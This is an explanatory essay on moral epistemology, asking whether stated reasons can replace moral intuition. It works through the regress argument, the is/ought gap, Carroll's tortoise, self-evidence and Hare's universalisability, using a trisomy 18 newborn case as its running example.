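# Can Discursive Justification Replace Moral Intuition?

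## What are moral intuition and discursive justification?

A moral intuition is a moral judgement, or an impression that a moral claim is true, that does not rest on inference from other beliefs. Discursive justification means supporting a judgement with stated reasons, so that another person can follow and check how those reasons bear on it. In moral epistemology, the study of how anyone can know or reasonably believe a moral claim, philosophers disagree about whether stated reasons alone can justify moral judgements or whether intuitions must provide some of the justification.

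In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan (2013) illustrates intuition with the example of torturing a cat. He immediately judges that it would be wrong, without needing to consult his other beliefs. Discursive justification is what a teacher offers when a student objects to a lower mark for a late essay and the teacher points to the deadline and penalty in the course handbook and the time stamp on the file. The student can check each of these and see how together they support the lower mark. The student may still think the penalty is too harsh, but the two can then argue about that specific point.

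A person can have both an intuition and reasons for the same judgment. Someone who finds the cruelty to the cat obviously wrong can add that the cat suffers needlessly.

### Four uses of the word "intuition"

A moral judgement is an intuition if the person did not derive it from other beliefs, however long it took to form. In ordinary speech, the word often just means a quick reaction. McMahan points out that a complicated case may need long study before any judgement forms, much as a viewer may have to examine the details of a complex artwork before judging it. Quick judgements may also have good reasons behind them. DeMarco and Ford (2006), in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, a paper on method in medical ethics, imagine a health professional who saves a life while causing some minor suffering, acts purely from habit, and is baffled when asked for a justification, though reasons for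 the habit are easy to give.

Other philosophers use "intuition" to mean a seeming, a state of mind in which something strikes a person as true. In *Moral Intuition*, Bedke compares such states to those in perception and memory, such as when it looks as if there is water on the road or when someone seems to remember locking the door. He distinguishes seemings from beliefs, hunches and guesses. He believes, on good evidence, that he was born on 18 March, but he does not find it intuitive. A seeming can also persist when a person no longer believes what seems true. Suppose a doctor could save five patients who need transplants by killing one healthy patient. To most people, the killing seems impermissible. A philosopher who becomes convinced that saving the greater number is always permissible will reject that verdict, but the killing may still seem wrong to her.

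McMahan applies the word "intuition" to the judgement itself, provided that the person has not inferred it. The same claim can therefore be an intuition for one person and not for another. Someone who finds it immediately compelling that killing people is generally wrong has an intuition. Someone who generalises from many particular killings that each seemed wrong does not have an intuition of the general claim, and neither does someone who deduces it from the premise that whatever God prohibits is wrong. McMahan also allows that intuitions can be learned, and that a religious upbringing or years of commitment to a moral theory may shape them.

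Finally, people sometimes call a considered judgement an intuition. A considered judgement, a term John Rawls made standard, is one that a person makes calmly, with adequate information and no personal stake. A person can reach such a judgement with or without inference. A hospital committee that spends a week with the records and reasons from written policy to a decision has made a considered judgement by inference. When a calm, well-informed bystander simply sees that a joke was cruel, that considered judgement is also an intuition.

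Only seemings and non-inferential beliefs are intuitions in the sense defined at the start. An objection to snap reactions may therefore not apply to them, since a person can arrive at an intuition slowly and calmly, knowing all the facts.

### Inference and the structure of justification

To infer is to base one belief on others that one takes to support it. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six and that it is now half past six may infer that the shop is shut. People often infer without noticing. In *Moral Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2018), Henry Richardson describes tacit reasoning as thinking that runs much like explicit reasoning but without any explicit attempt to reach a well-supported answer. So a judgement that feels immediate may rest on an inference, and introspection is not a reliable way to tell whether it does.

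A belief has non-inferential justification when its justification does not come from other beliefs. Perception is the usual example. A person who sees a tree in front of her seems to have good grounds for believing that it is there, though she has not argued her way to the belief. A belief is not justified merely because nobody inferred it. A bigot's contempt for strangers, for example, may involve no inference, but that does not justify it.

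Bedke offers a principle connecting intuition to justification. If a claim seems true to someone, and she believes it on that basis, then her belief has some justification, which later evidence can defeat. On his account, she moves directly from the intuition to the belief, without relying on a further belief about her own psychology, such as "I have an intuition that this is wrong". Bedke doubts that it matters much whether this step counts as an inference. He thinks it matters whether the step can produce justified beliefs. His doubt is a useful warning against relying on the word "non-inferential" to settle the argument, but the distinction is still real, because a seeming is not a premise that another person can inspect.

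Foundationalism is the view that all justification ultimately rests on beliefs that are justified non-inferentially. Every other belief is justified by inference from these. Foundations need not be certain, and a foundationalist can allow that further evidence may overturn them. Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another within a whole system, so no belief is justified on its own. McMahan reports that philosophers generally think coherentism accommodates reasoning from intuitions more readily than foundationalism does. Although coherentists recognise no privileged starting points, they can treat intuitions as some of the beliefs that the system has to fit together.

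### Three ways to depend on an intuition

A judgement may depend on an intuition for its origin, for its justification, or for the settling of a dispute about it.

An intuition can lead someone to a moral conclusion without being part of its justification. For example, a nurse feels uneasy about a rule that admits visitors to the ward only in the afternoon. This leads her to check the records, where she finds that patients whose relatives work day shifts rarely have visitors, and she concludes that the rule is unfair. She would never have looked without the intuition, but she can now defend her conclusion with the records and a principle about equal treatment, and need not mention her unease.

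A judgement depends on an intuition for its justification when it would lose support if the intuition carried no weight. For example, many philosophers reject the principle that saving the greater number is always permissible, because killing the healthy patient in the transplant case seems wrong to them. If that intuition carried no weight, they would lose this particular objection to the principle.

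Two physicians may agree on all the facts and values at stake and disagree only about whether the benefit of an operation outweighs its risk. DeMarco and Ford distinguish deliberative balancing, in which people give reasons for ranking one value above another in a particular case, from intuitive balancing, in which they give none. If the physicians run out of reasons and finally agree because one ranking strikes them both as right, they have settled their dispute by intuition.

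One of these forms of dependence can exist without the others. An intuition that both physicians share can end their argument even if it is a prejudice that justifies nothing. An intuition might also justify a belief for the person who has it without helping to persuade a colleague who lacks it. And if a psychologist showed that nearly all moral judgements begin as gut reactions, whether those judgements are justified would remain an open question.

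### The replacement claim and its motives

The replacement claim is that stated reasons can fully justify moral judgements, without intuitions providing any of the justification. Because the claim concerns only justification, its defenders can grant that intuitions prompt inquiry, or that people in a hurry should act on them.

The claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, no intuition justifies anything, whether it is about a particular case or a general principle. In the weak form, intuitions about particular cases don't justify anything, but intuitions about general principles might.

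A second medical example from Bedke shows the difference. A doctor has one dose of a drug, which will save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Most people find it permissible to save the five, though they reject killing one patient to save five by transplant. A philosopher who accepts the weak form may not use either verdict as evidence for or against the principle that saving the greater number is always permissible, but she may accept the principle because it seems true to her on reflection. Under the strong form she may not do that either. She needs an argument for the principle, and its premises must not rest on intuition.

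Peter Singer's position in a 1974 essay, which McMahan quotes, is close to the weak form. Singer proposed assuming that people's particular intuitive judgements probably come from abandoned religions, distorted attitudes to sex and the body, and customs that served the needs of long-gone societies. On that assumption, "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". His proposal does not apply to intuitions about general principles. Bedke reports that Michael Huemer takes a similar but more moderate view. Huemer is inclined to put more trust in formal intuitions, such as the intuition that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

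One motive for replacing intuitions is that they conflict. McMahan observes that some people think nothing could justify intentionally killing a person, while others would allow it when it is the only way to save a larger number of innocent people. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose arguments Bedke summarises, adds that in many moral disagreements there is no reason to think one party is more likely to be right. If each side has only its own intuition to offer, neither has given the other a reason to change its mind.

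Singer's suspicion about the sources of intuitions supplies another motive, and Sinnott-Armstrong extends it to self-interest, emotion and the influence of the rich and powerful. Singer would set particular intuitions aside. Sinnott-Armstrong asks for confirming evidence before anyone relies on an intuition, or else for grounds to think that it has escaped these distortions. McMahan concludes from such facts only that intuitions are fallible and that no special faculty of moral perception delivers them. Only Singer's conclusion amounts to replacement, and the bare fact that some intuitions have bad sources does not justify it, since people can also argue from premises that they accepted out of prejudice.

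The remaining motive is that an opponent who is offered only an intuition, such as "it just seems wrong", has no premise to deny and no step to test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richardson objects to explaining verdicts about conflicting considerations by appeal to a special faculty of intuition, because this "cuts inquiry short". Elsewhere he complains that balancing values against one another "tends to mask the real reasons at work". He also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people often have nothing to say when asked to defend their moral intuitions.

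This complaint is about settling disputes. It counts against intuitive justification only if we also assume that a judgement is unjustified unless the person who makes it can state her grounds to others. Bernard Williams thought that demand was misplaced in personal deliberation. Much of the disagreement over the replacement claim is about whether to accept this assumption.

### The case of the newborn

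These questions arise in practice in medical ethics, where clinicians and parents have to reach decisions together and explain them. In 1990, Richardson discussed the case of a severely malformed newborn, which involved a norm against deliberate killing, a norm of respecting parents' reasonable choices, and a duty to benefit patients. Strong (2000), in *Specified principlism*, objected that advocates of Richardson's method had never shown it resolving a detailed clinical case, and he supplied a fuller case.

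DeMarco and Ford describe a newborn girl with trisomy 18, a syndrome caused by an extra copy of chromosome 18. She has serious heart defects and oesophageal atresia, which means that her oesophagus does not reach her stomach, so she cannot feed by swallowing. She has a 10% chance of surviving her first year, and if she survives she will have severe cognitive impairment. Her parents do not want surgery to repair the oesophagus or continued artificial nutrition and hydration.

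The figures come from the case itself, and the 10% is somewhat low for trisomy 18 in general. The best check is *Ten year survival of children with trisomy 13 or trisomy 18* (2023), a study of birth registries in nine Western European countries that covered 602 live births with trisomy 18 between 1995 and 2014. An estimated 38% of the infants were alive at four weeks, 13% at one year and 8% at ten years. The 95% confidence interval for the one-year figure was 10% to 17%, so Strong's number is at its lower edge. Ludorf, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Survival Among Children With Trisomy 13 and Trisomy 18*, found similar ten-year survival, 8.6%, among 503 infants born in Texas. Ten-year survival there was 6.6% for infants with the full trisomy, in whom essentially every cell carries the whole extra chromosome, but 43.8% for the 32 infants with a mosaic or partial form.

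Hospitals that treat more intensively report higher survival rates. Caggiano, Persia and colleagues (2026), in *Survival in infants with trisomy 18, palliative care and ethical reflections*, cite a range of 3% to 25% for survival past the first year, depending on the care given, and found 50% at one year among 32 patients at their own hospital in Rome. That sample is small, and they suggest that the hospital's religious character may encourage intervention. Their results are less hopeful for an infant like Strong's, because heart surgery was associated with better survival in children with minor heart defects but made no detectable difference in those with major ones, only six of whom had an operation.

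A survival rate can also partly reflect earlier decisions about whom to treat, as the results of *Poorer survival in prenatally diagnosed trisomy 18 infants* (2026), a single-centre study, suggest. Of the 15 infants diagnosed before birth, 5 received intensive care, compared with 9 of the 10 diagnosed after birth. Three of the 15 and six of the 10 survived to leave hospital. The difference in care was statistically significant, but the difference in survival was not in so small a group. Doctors who cite such a rate as a reason to withhold treatment are relying partly on the results of earlier decisions to do so.

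Professional guidance has also changed. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2025) now advises medical teams to explore both comfort care and medically appropriate treatment with families, because some of these children survive into childhood or beyond with interventions such as heart surgery. The abstract of the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Guidance for Caring for Infants and Children* describes severe neurodevelopmental impairment as universal in the syndrome, so that part of Strong's description still holds. The abstract also rejects treating these infants differently because of the diagnosis alone. Parents and physicians can check all of this evidence and could agree on every figure, yet still disagree about whether to operate.

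## Must every chain of moral reasons end in an intuition?

The main argument against the replacement claim is that people eventually run out of reasons to give. Suppose a physician thinks it would be wrong to hide the survival figures from the parents of the newborn girl with trisomy 18. Her reason is that parents who don't know the figures might choose treatment that makes the girl suffer for nothing. She thinks it is wrong to make a child suffer when no good comes of it, because suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it. If a colleague asks why suffering is bad, she will probably have nothing to add.

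### The regress argument

Philosophers call the general form of this difficulty the regress argument. It runs as follows:

1. A justified belief gets its justification either from other beliefs or non-inferentially.
2. A belief can justify another belief only if it is itself justified.
3. So each belief in a chain of reasons needs a justification of its own.
4. The chain must therefore go on for ever, circle back to a belief already in it, stop at a belief that nothing justifies, or stop at a belief with non-inferential justification.
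5. An endless chain justifies nothing, and neither does a circle or an unjustified stopping point.
6. So if any moral belief is justified, its chain of reasons ends in at least one belief with non-inferential justification.

The physician could in theory keep giving new reasons forever. She could argue in a circle by saying that suffering is bad because it is wrong to make a child suffer. She could admit that she merely assumes that suffering is bad. Or she could be justified in believing it without having derived it from anything else.

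In *The Role of Intuition in Moral Knowledge*, Smyth (2022) supports the second and fifth steps with examples about the weather. If he infers from a guess that it was 39 °C yesterday, his conclusion is no better justified than the guess. He also cannot justify the 39 °C claim by pointing out that it was 102.2 °F, because that is the same claim on another scale. Nobody can work through an infinite series of reasons to reach a justification at the end. Coherentists reject the fifth step because they allow beliefs to justify one another.

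Someone can accept all six steps without accepting that moral intuitions justify anything, because the belief at the end of the chain might not be a moral one. For all the argument has shown so far, the physician's reasons could end in something she perceives, such as that the baby is in pain.

### From "is" to "ought"

The regress leads to a moral intuition only on the further premise that non-moral beliefs never justify a moral belief by themselves. If that is right, the physician's reasons must include a moral belief, the reasons for that belief must include another, and so on back to a moral intuition, which is a moral belief that she has not inferred from anything.

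William Frankena gave a well-known defence of the premise, which Sparks discusses at length in *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument*. Frankena argued that someone who calls an act wrong because it injures a person is tacitly assuming the moral principle that injurious acts are wrong, even though she seems to be relying on a fact alone. Without that principle, the word "wrong" would appear in her conclusion but not in her premises.

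Logicians have found odd exceptions. "The ward is open" entails that either the ward is open or the surgeon ought to apologise. Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, describes Toomas Karmo's view that all valid derivations of "ought" from "is" are trivial, and that none with true, wholly non-ethical premises reaches an ethical conclusion. But even if Karmo was right about what premises entail, the regress argument is about what they justify.

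Sparks thinks that philosophers have confused entailment with justification. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true. The evidence for most justified beliefs does not entail them. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever and a blood count may be mistaken, but she can still be justified. So even if no set of facts entails that an act is wrong, the facts might justify believing that it is.

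He also doubts that people believe the principles Frankena ascribes to them. Suppose a woman drops a bowling ball out of a window, and an onlooker judges that she acted wrongly. The onlooker doesn't believe that dropping a bowling ball out of a window is always wrong, or that causing injury always is. A weaker principle, that injury always counts against an act, is also disputable, because some people think a punishment can be right partly because it hurts. One can fall back on the principle that, other things being equal, injurious acts are wrong. But it is unclear what justifies that principle, or what it adds to the fact that this act was injurious.

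Sparks concludes that non-moral beliefs may justify all our moral beliefs, a view he calls moral inferentialism. He bases even the belief that pain is bad on facts such as that people want not to be in pain. On this view, the physician's chain can end in ordinary facts about the girl and her parents, with no moral intuition among its premises.

This is a good objection to the claim that there must always be a moral premise, but it gives less support to the claim that discursive justification can replace moral intuition. A colleague might grant that the girl will suffer and would want not to, and still not see why this makes it wrong to hide the figures. Sparks allows that people may fail to "see" the relevance of a fact, and his remedy is to describe and examine the facts again. That may well work, but the colleague will then have seen their relevance without an argument for it, and discursive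 justification was supposed to let other people check how a reason bears on a conclusion. Sparks's own evidence that people can justifiably move from fact to verdict without a principle is an "inspection of cases", which has force only for readers who find the moves in those cases reasonable.

### Difficult cases

A single step from the facts to a verdict looks much less reasonable in a difficult case. In *Difficult Cases and the Epistemic Justification of Moral Belief*, Schechter discusses moral questions that stay hard even when everyone knows the relevant non-moral facts, such as whether to send a child to a public or a private school, given what the local schools are like. He claims that nobody can justifiably infer the answer in one step from a complete non-moral description of the case. The thinker has to pick out the considerations that matter morally, recognise that they matter, and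 weigh them against one another. She can do this tacitly and need not get every consideration right, but she must have some appreciation of what is at stake.

A physician might read the newborn's whole file, covering the heart defects, the condition of the oesophagus, the chance of survival and the parents' wishes, and conclude directly that surgeons should not operate. If she could not tell even vaguely which of these facts counted for or against surgery, her belief would be unjustified on Schechter's view, even if it were true.

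His claim differs from the one about "is" and "ought". He thinks that in an easy case a person may perhaps go directly from a fact to a moral conclusion. For example, if an act would cause a great deal of suffering and the alternatives would not, the person may conclude directly that this counts against the act. In a difficult case, he thinks the single step would be unacceptable even if moral principles were added to the description. If the physician wrote "suffering is bad" and "parents' wishes matter" at the top of the file, she would still have to work out what these principles imply for this child.

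Schechter says that he has no "fancy philosophical argument" for the claim, and that it simply seems evident when one considers cases. So he defends a principle about justification by appeal to an intuition, though not a moral one. He also draws a comparison with science and mathematics, where nobody can justifiably leap from a mass of data to a complex theory, or from a few axioms to a difficult theorem, without some grasp of how the one supports the other. In matters of taste, by contrast, a person who finds durian delicious needs no further considerations to be justified in believing that it is. Schechter concedes that the comparison with science is imperfect, since a verdict on one case is not much like a whole scientific theory.

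Schechter thinks that trusting a bare flash of insight is unjustified, but he makes exceptions for testimony and for people with a good track record. The mathematician Ramanujan, for example, is famous for stating complex identities without any idea of how to prove them. If someone has checked many such insights and found them correct, that record can justify her in trusting the next one.

This is awkward for intuitionists, because a verdict on a hard case can seem true to someone who has no grasp of the considerations behind it. Schechter denies that such a seeming is enough to justify belief, though he leaves open whether it provides a little justification. But his claim does little to help intuitionists' opponents. The appreciation he requires may be tacit, so the thinker may be unable to state it. It must also be a justified state of some kind. If the physician thinks that the pain of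 surgery matters more than a slim chance of reaching a first birthday, something must justify her in giving the pain that weight, and the regress starts again.

### Carroll's tortoise

Suppose that the physician could state all of this, weights included, so that her verdict followed by strict logic. She would still be relying on something for which she had given no argument. Lewis Carroll made the point in 1895 with a comic dialogue. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

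- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So these two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z must be true if they are, and he challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, but points out that he could accept all three premises and still not accept Z unless he also granted D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants that too, and then asks for E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing in his notebook, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several millions to come.

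Achilles goes wrong by treating a rule of inference as one more premise. However many premises he collects, somebody has to draw the conclusion from them, and no premise can do that for her. The same point limits a requirement that Smyth includes in the regress argument. He holds that a person needs some reason to think that her grounds support her conclusion, since otherwise she might infer yesterday's temperature from the sight of seven doves flying south. That is sensible, but if meeting the requirement always took another premise, nobody could ever meet it. (Rules for applying other rules lead to a similar regress.)

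Some intuitionists think moral intuition is like the intuition we already rely on in logic. In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer argues that even judgements of logic rest on how things seem. If Socrates is a man and all men are inconsiderate, it seems to follow that Socrates is inconsiderate. If Socrates and all men are inconsiderate, it does not seem to follow that Socrates is a platypus. People can tell good inferences from bad ones this way without first proving that they can.

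Lewis Carroll's tortoise story refutes the view that we should accept nothing without argument. But the claim that discursive justification can replace moral intuition is more modest. Its defenders can trust logic without argument and still refuse to trust moral intuitions, and they have some reason to treat the two differently. Someone who refused to infer anything could not argue at all, even against inference, while someone who doubts that promises are binding can still argue about everything else.

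Sparks uses the dialogue for nearly the opposite purpose. If people can infer one thing from another without believing a principle that connects them, then perhaps they can infer that an act is wrong from the facts about it without believing a moral principle. Frankena had anticipated this move and could not see how such a "rule of inference" would differ in substance from the principle that injurious acts are wrong. Sparks answers that inferring is something people do, so its usefulness can justify it. A diner who isn't sure whether harming animals is wrong may still reasonably infer, to be safe, that she shouldn't order the steak. But she is being careful because she already thinks that harming animals might be wrong. Frankena's doubt seems at least partly right, because a person who is ready to infer "this is wrong" from "this will make her suffer for nothing" has taken a moral stand,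 even if she never states it as a premise.

### Self-evident principles and seemings

Intuitionists still have to explain how a moral belief can be justified when no other belief supports it. According to Fanselow's *Self-Evidence and Disagreement in Ethics*, the beliefs they need must be justified, or they could hardly justify anything else, and must not need further beliefs to justify them, or the regress would begin again. Many intuitionists have proposed self-evident propositions for this role.

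Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, set a high standard for them. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, lists four conditions that a seemingly self-evident proposition must meet in order to have the highest certainty we can attain:

1. Its terms must be clear and precise.
2. Careful reflection must confirm that it is self-evident. People easily mistake a strong feeling for an insight, or an opinion that they have heard many times.
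3. The propositions that a person accepts as self-evident must be consistent with one another.
4. Other people must not deny it. If I have no more reason to suspect error in another mind than in my own, then disagreement should shake my confidence.

Sidgwick thought the maxims of everyday morality generally fail. Nearly everyone accepts them while they are vague, but the agreement disappears once they are made precise. In the newborn's case, for example, few physicians would reject the norm against deliberate killing, but they may well disagree once it is precise enough to settle whether stopping artificial nutrition counts as killing. Sidgwick also warned against "sham-axioms", which look certain only because they are close to tautologies. "Doctors ought to give appropriate care" is one if "appropriate care" just means the care they ought to give. One of the few principles he thought survived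 is that each person's good matters as much as anybody else's.

Other people can help apply these tests by pointing out a vague term or a contradiction, or simply by disagreeing. This makes Sidgwick's intuitions much less private than critics of intuition tend to suppose. Still, nobody derives the axiom from the fact that it passed the tests. Sidgwick calls the absence of disagreement a "negative condition" of certainty, meaning that we cannot be certain without it, and he denies that general agreement by itself makes a proposition self-evident to those who accept it on that ground.

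In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), W. D. Ross thought that everyday morality contains several self-evident principles about pro tanto duties, such as keeping promises and returning favours. These duties always count in favour of an act, but other duties can outweigh them. The principles become evident without proof, but only to someone who has reached "sufficient mental maturity" and has given them enough attention. Ross compares this with learning arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then finds the same with balls on a wire, and eventually sees that it must be so for any two and two. In the same way, people first see that keeping a particular promise is pro tanto right, and later see that this holds for promises in general.

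For Ross, what a person ought to do all things considered is never self-evident, and no one can deduce it from the principles. In the newborn's case, he could say that the duties to benefit the girl and not to harm her are self-evident, while the decision about surgery is a matter of "probable opinion". So he does not offer intuition as a way to be certain about hard cases.

Ross's maturity condition explains why children don't see the principles. It works less well for adults who have thought about a principle for years and still reject it. If rejecting the principle is the only sign that they are immature, no amount of dissent could count against it. An intuitionist who uses the condition needs some independent sign of immaturity, such as evidence that the dissenter has misread the principle or has not considered examples.

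Bedke reports in *Intuitionism in Ethics* that the contemporary philosopher Robert Audi defines a self-evident proposition more exactly, as a truth that one is justified in believing if one adequately understands it, and that one knows if one believes it on the basis of that understanding. Such a truth need not be obvious. Audi thinks it is self-evident that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, though many people have to think before they see how. A self-evident truth can also have an argument in its favour. Ross wrote that his principles "cannot be proved", but on Audi's account they simply don't need proof. A good argument for keeping promises would therefore not show that the duty isn't self-evident. Someone who understands the duty and also knows the argument may have two separate justifications for believing in it.

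It is harder to explain how understanding a moral principle could be enough to justify believing it. Anyone who understands the word "vixen" can see that a vixen is female, but moral principles do not look like definitions. Sarah McGrath, whom Bedke quotes, observes that it is obviously wrong to encourage children to smoke, yet a person could understand that claim without being justified in believing it, presumably because they would also have to know what smoking does. Audi's best candidates are simpler. He suggests that anyone who grasps the concept of a moral reason can see, on reflection, that the agony of being burned with a red-hot poker is a reason not to burn someone. Bedke objects that a person could have all the right concepts, reflect carefully and still disagree, and that this mistake would be nothing like denying that vixens are female. He is probably right, so Audi needs another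 account of what such a person has failed to understand.

Michael Huemer avoids this problem by starting from seemings. He defends the principle that Bedke uses to connect intuition with justification, and he calls it phenomenal conservatism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* quotes a version from 2007. On this version, if a claim seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it as long as she has no defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim false or to distrust the way it seems. The principle covers perception and memory as well as moral intuition.

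Huemer argues that nobody can avoid relying on how things seem. In a familiar optical illusion, two equal lines look unequal. We can correct the mistake with a ruler, but only because both lines seem to be two inches long when we measure them. If we had to prove that each source of appearances was reliable before we trusted it, we could not trust sight, memory or reasoning any more than intuition, since any proof would have to use some of them. Sceptics also argue from premises that seem true to them.

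A critic could accept this for sight and logic but make an exception for morality. Huemer thinks that would be arbitrary, because almost everyone accepts some non-moral intuitions, such as that nothing can be completely red and completely blue at the same time. The critic then has to say what is wrong with moral intuitions in particular. But Huemer's principle is also very permissive. If it simply seems to a bigot that strangers matter less, he has some justification for believing it until he meets a reason for doubt. Huemer can reply that such reasons are easy to find, and that a little justification is not enough to make a belief reasonable all things considered. This is still a serious objection for anyone who thinks that prejudice has no justification at all.

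### Endless reasons and unquestioned assumptions

The intuitionists' answers matter only if the other responses to the regress fail, and two of these would suit a defender of the replacement claim. One is infinitism, which accepts that reasons go on forever. Sparks cites Peter Klein as a defender of the general view, but finds nobody who defends it for morality. An infinitist can say that a belief is justified as long as a further reason is always available when somebody asks for one. On this view nobody has to recite the whole series, so the fact that nobody could is not a decisive objection.

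An infinitist needs an endless series of reasons, and these are hard to find. The physician ran out after three, and it is hard to think of a fourth that is any clearer than "suffering is bad". An endless series would also not be enough, because a person could invent one in which each claim, if true, would support the one before it, and the first supports the conclusion that suffering is good. An infinitist therefore has to say what makes one endless series better than another. If she says that some of its members are credible in their own right, she is relying on non-inferential justification again.

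Contextualists, such as Mark Timmons, reject the second step of the regress argument. According to Sparks, they allow unjustified beliefs to justify others. On one version of this idea, inquiry may properly stop at assumptions that nobody involved has reason to question. Nobody on the ward doubts that suffering is bad, so the physician can use it as a premise without defending it. Her stated reasons justify her conclusion, even though nothing, including intuition, justifies the assumption behind them. Most practical arguments work this way, and this is a much more promising model for the replacement claim than an endless chain.

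But people can share a bad assumption. Suppose everyone on a ward assumes that a diagnosis of trisomy 18 alone rules out surgery, a view the American Academy of Pediatrics now rejects. A contextualist would not want to say that their decisions are justified just because nobody has objected. She can answer that they had reason to question the assumption, whether or not anyone did, but then she needs to say what counts as such a reason. New survival figures might. A nurse who meets one of these children might also feel that it is plainly unfair to refuse the child surgery just because of her diagnosis. If that feeling counts as a reason to reopen the question, intuitions have some authority after all. If it does not, a group with no conflicting principles and no new facts could continue an unfair practice and be fully justified.

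Sparks sets both views aside for another reason. They do not clearly show how a person can defend a belief from her own point of view. This objection is only partly fair to contextualism, since the physician can defend her conclusion to anyone who shares her assumptions. She can't defend the assumptions themselves, so the support her stated reasons provide is conditional on them. A contextualist and an intuitionist will disagree about whether that amounts to full justification.

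### Which starting points, and how secure?

If the chain does end in a moral intuition, the regress argument doesn't show which one. It might be an intuition about a single act. H. A. Prichard, another early twentieth-century intuitionist whom Bedke discusses, thought that people can grasp a particular obligation as immediately as they grasp that a three-sided figure has three angles. The intuition might also be as abstract as Sidgwick's principle that each person's good is equally important. A single intuition could be enough if everything else followed from it and the facts.

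The argument therefore does not count against the weak form of the replacement claim, which bars only intuitions about particular cases. A physician whose reasons end in the general belief that suffering is bad complies with it. The argument poses a greater problem for the strong form, whose defenders must find a moral argument that never relies on an uninferred moral belief, or show that facts alone, an endless series of reasons, a coherent system of beliefs or an unjustified assumption can support a moral conclusion.

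The starting points also need not be certain. Smyth reports the objection that we can never be sure we have found a foundational belief, so we would have to confirm it before building on it. Huemer replies that a person who seems to see a glass of water on a table is justified in believing it is there. If her hand then passes through it, and a dozen other people in the room see nothing, she can change her mind, but this does not show that she was unjustified before. He thinks moral starting points can be open to revision in the same way.

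Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, holds that all justification for evaluative beliefs comes ultimately from intuition, but that intuitionists should probably give up many of the moral beliefs that most people share. He would give less weight to the kinds of intuition most open to bias and more to the rest, and he expects the resulting moral theory to be quite far from common sense.

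## Can a moral theory be built without moral intuitions?

Four twentieth-century philosophers tried to build a moral theory without relying on moral intuitions, as the strong form of the replacement claim requires. R. M. Hare started from the meanings of moral words, Richard Brandt from the desires people would still have if they were fully informed, Alan Gewirth from the fact that people act for purposes, and Jürgen Habermas from what people take for granted when they argue.

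### The charge of hidden intuitions

Ronzoni and Valentini, in *Taking Moral Intuitions Seriously, but not Dogmatically*, argue that no moral theory can do without intuitions. They think any theory presented as free of them either rests on doubtful metaphysics or contains disguised intuitions.

One of Ronzoni and Valentini's main examples is utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to maximise overall utility, usually understood as happiness or the satisfaction of preferences. Utilitarians commonly reason that utility is good and ought to be pursued, that more is better than less, and that nobody's utility counts for more than anybody else's, so we should maximise the total. Ronzoni and Valentini ask what makes utility good. If it is good because people desire it, a utilitarian has to explain why other things people desire don't count, and why we should maximise the total instead of sharing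 it out equally. Culture also shapes desires as much as it shapes intuitions. If utility is good whatever people desire, the utilitarian needs a theory of objective goodness, which is no easier to defend than a special faculty for perceiving moral truths.

Ronzoni and Valentini also point out that many utilitarians, when told that their theory could permit slavery, reply that slavery would never maximise utility. They take this as a sign that utilitarians also feel the force of the intuition that slavery is wrong. This is weak evidence, because people often answer an objection on their opponents' terms without accepting those terms, and a utilitarian has good reason to do so when trying to persuade people who hate slavery.

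The charge that a theory relies on hidden intuitions is only interesting if those intuitions are moral. Anyone who argues relies on intuitions about logic, as Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise showed. People also rely on intuitions about meaning, such as that a married man can't be a bachelor, and about agency, such as that someone who wants an end has a reason to take the only means to it. Discursive justification could rely on all of these and still replace moral intuition. To show that a theory relies on moral intuition, a critic has to find a step that concerns how people ought to treat one another and that someone could reject without making a mistake about logic, language or what it is to act.

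### Hare: from the word "ought" to utilitarianism

Hare gave the fullest version of his argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, we can set it out in five steps:

1. Moral judgements are prescriptive. Someone who sincerely agrees that she ought to do something accepts an instruction to do it.
2. They are also universalisable. Someone who makes a moral judgement about one situation must make the same judgement about any situation with the same general features, whoever occupies each role.
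3. So before making a moral judgement, she must ask whether she could accept the instruction from the position of each person it affects.
4. To suppose that she is in another person's position is to give that person's preferences the weight they would have if they were hers.
5. She must therefore weigh everyone's preferences equally, according to their strength, and can accept only the instruction that best satisfies them overall.

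In his earlier book *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B would like to imprison A. But if B says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which C should imprison him, and he probably won't want that. The argument still has some force if B has no debts, because he must also accept that he should go to prison if he were ever in A's position.

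In 1963 Hare admitted that a "fanatic" could escape his argument. A creditor might be so devoted to punishing debtors that he would willingly go to prison himself if he were in debt. Hare later tried to solve this problem by treating the fanatic's ideal as one more preference, which the debtors' combined preferences would normally outweigh.

Hare openly relied on intuitions about meaning. In *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, Munzer (1984) explains that Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned growing up, such as "Keep your promises". At the critical level, they choose between such principles and resolve conflicts among them, using facts, logic and "linguistic intuitions" but no moral intuitions. In *Essays on bioethics*, Hare (1999) applied this to abortion. He thought it futile to appeal to intuitions we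 happen to have acquired, because the question is what our intuitions ought to be.

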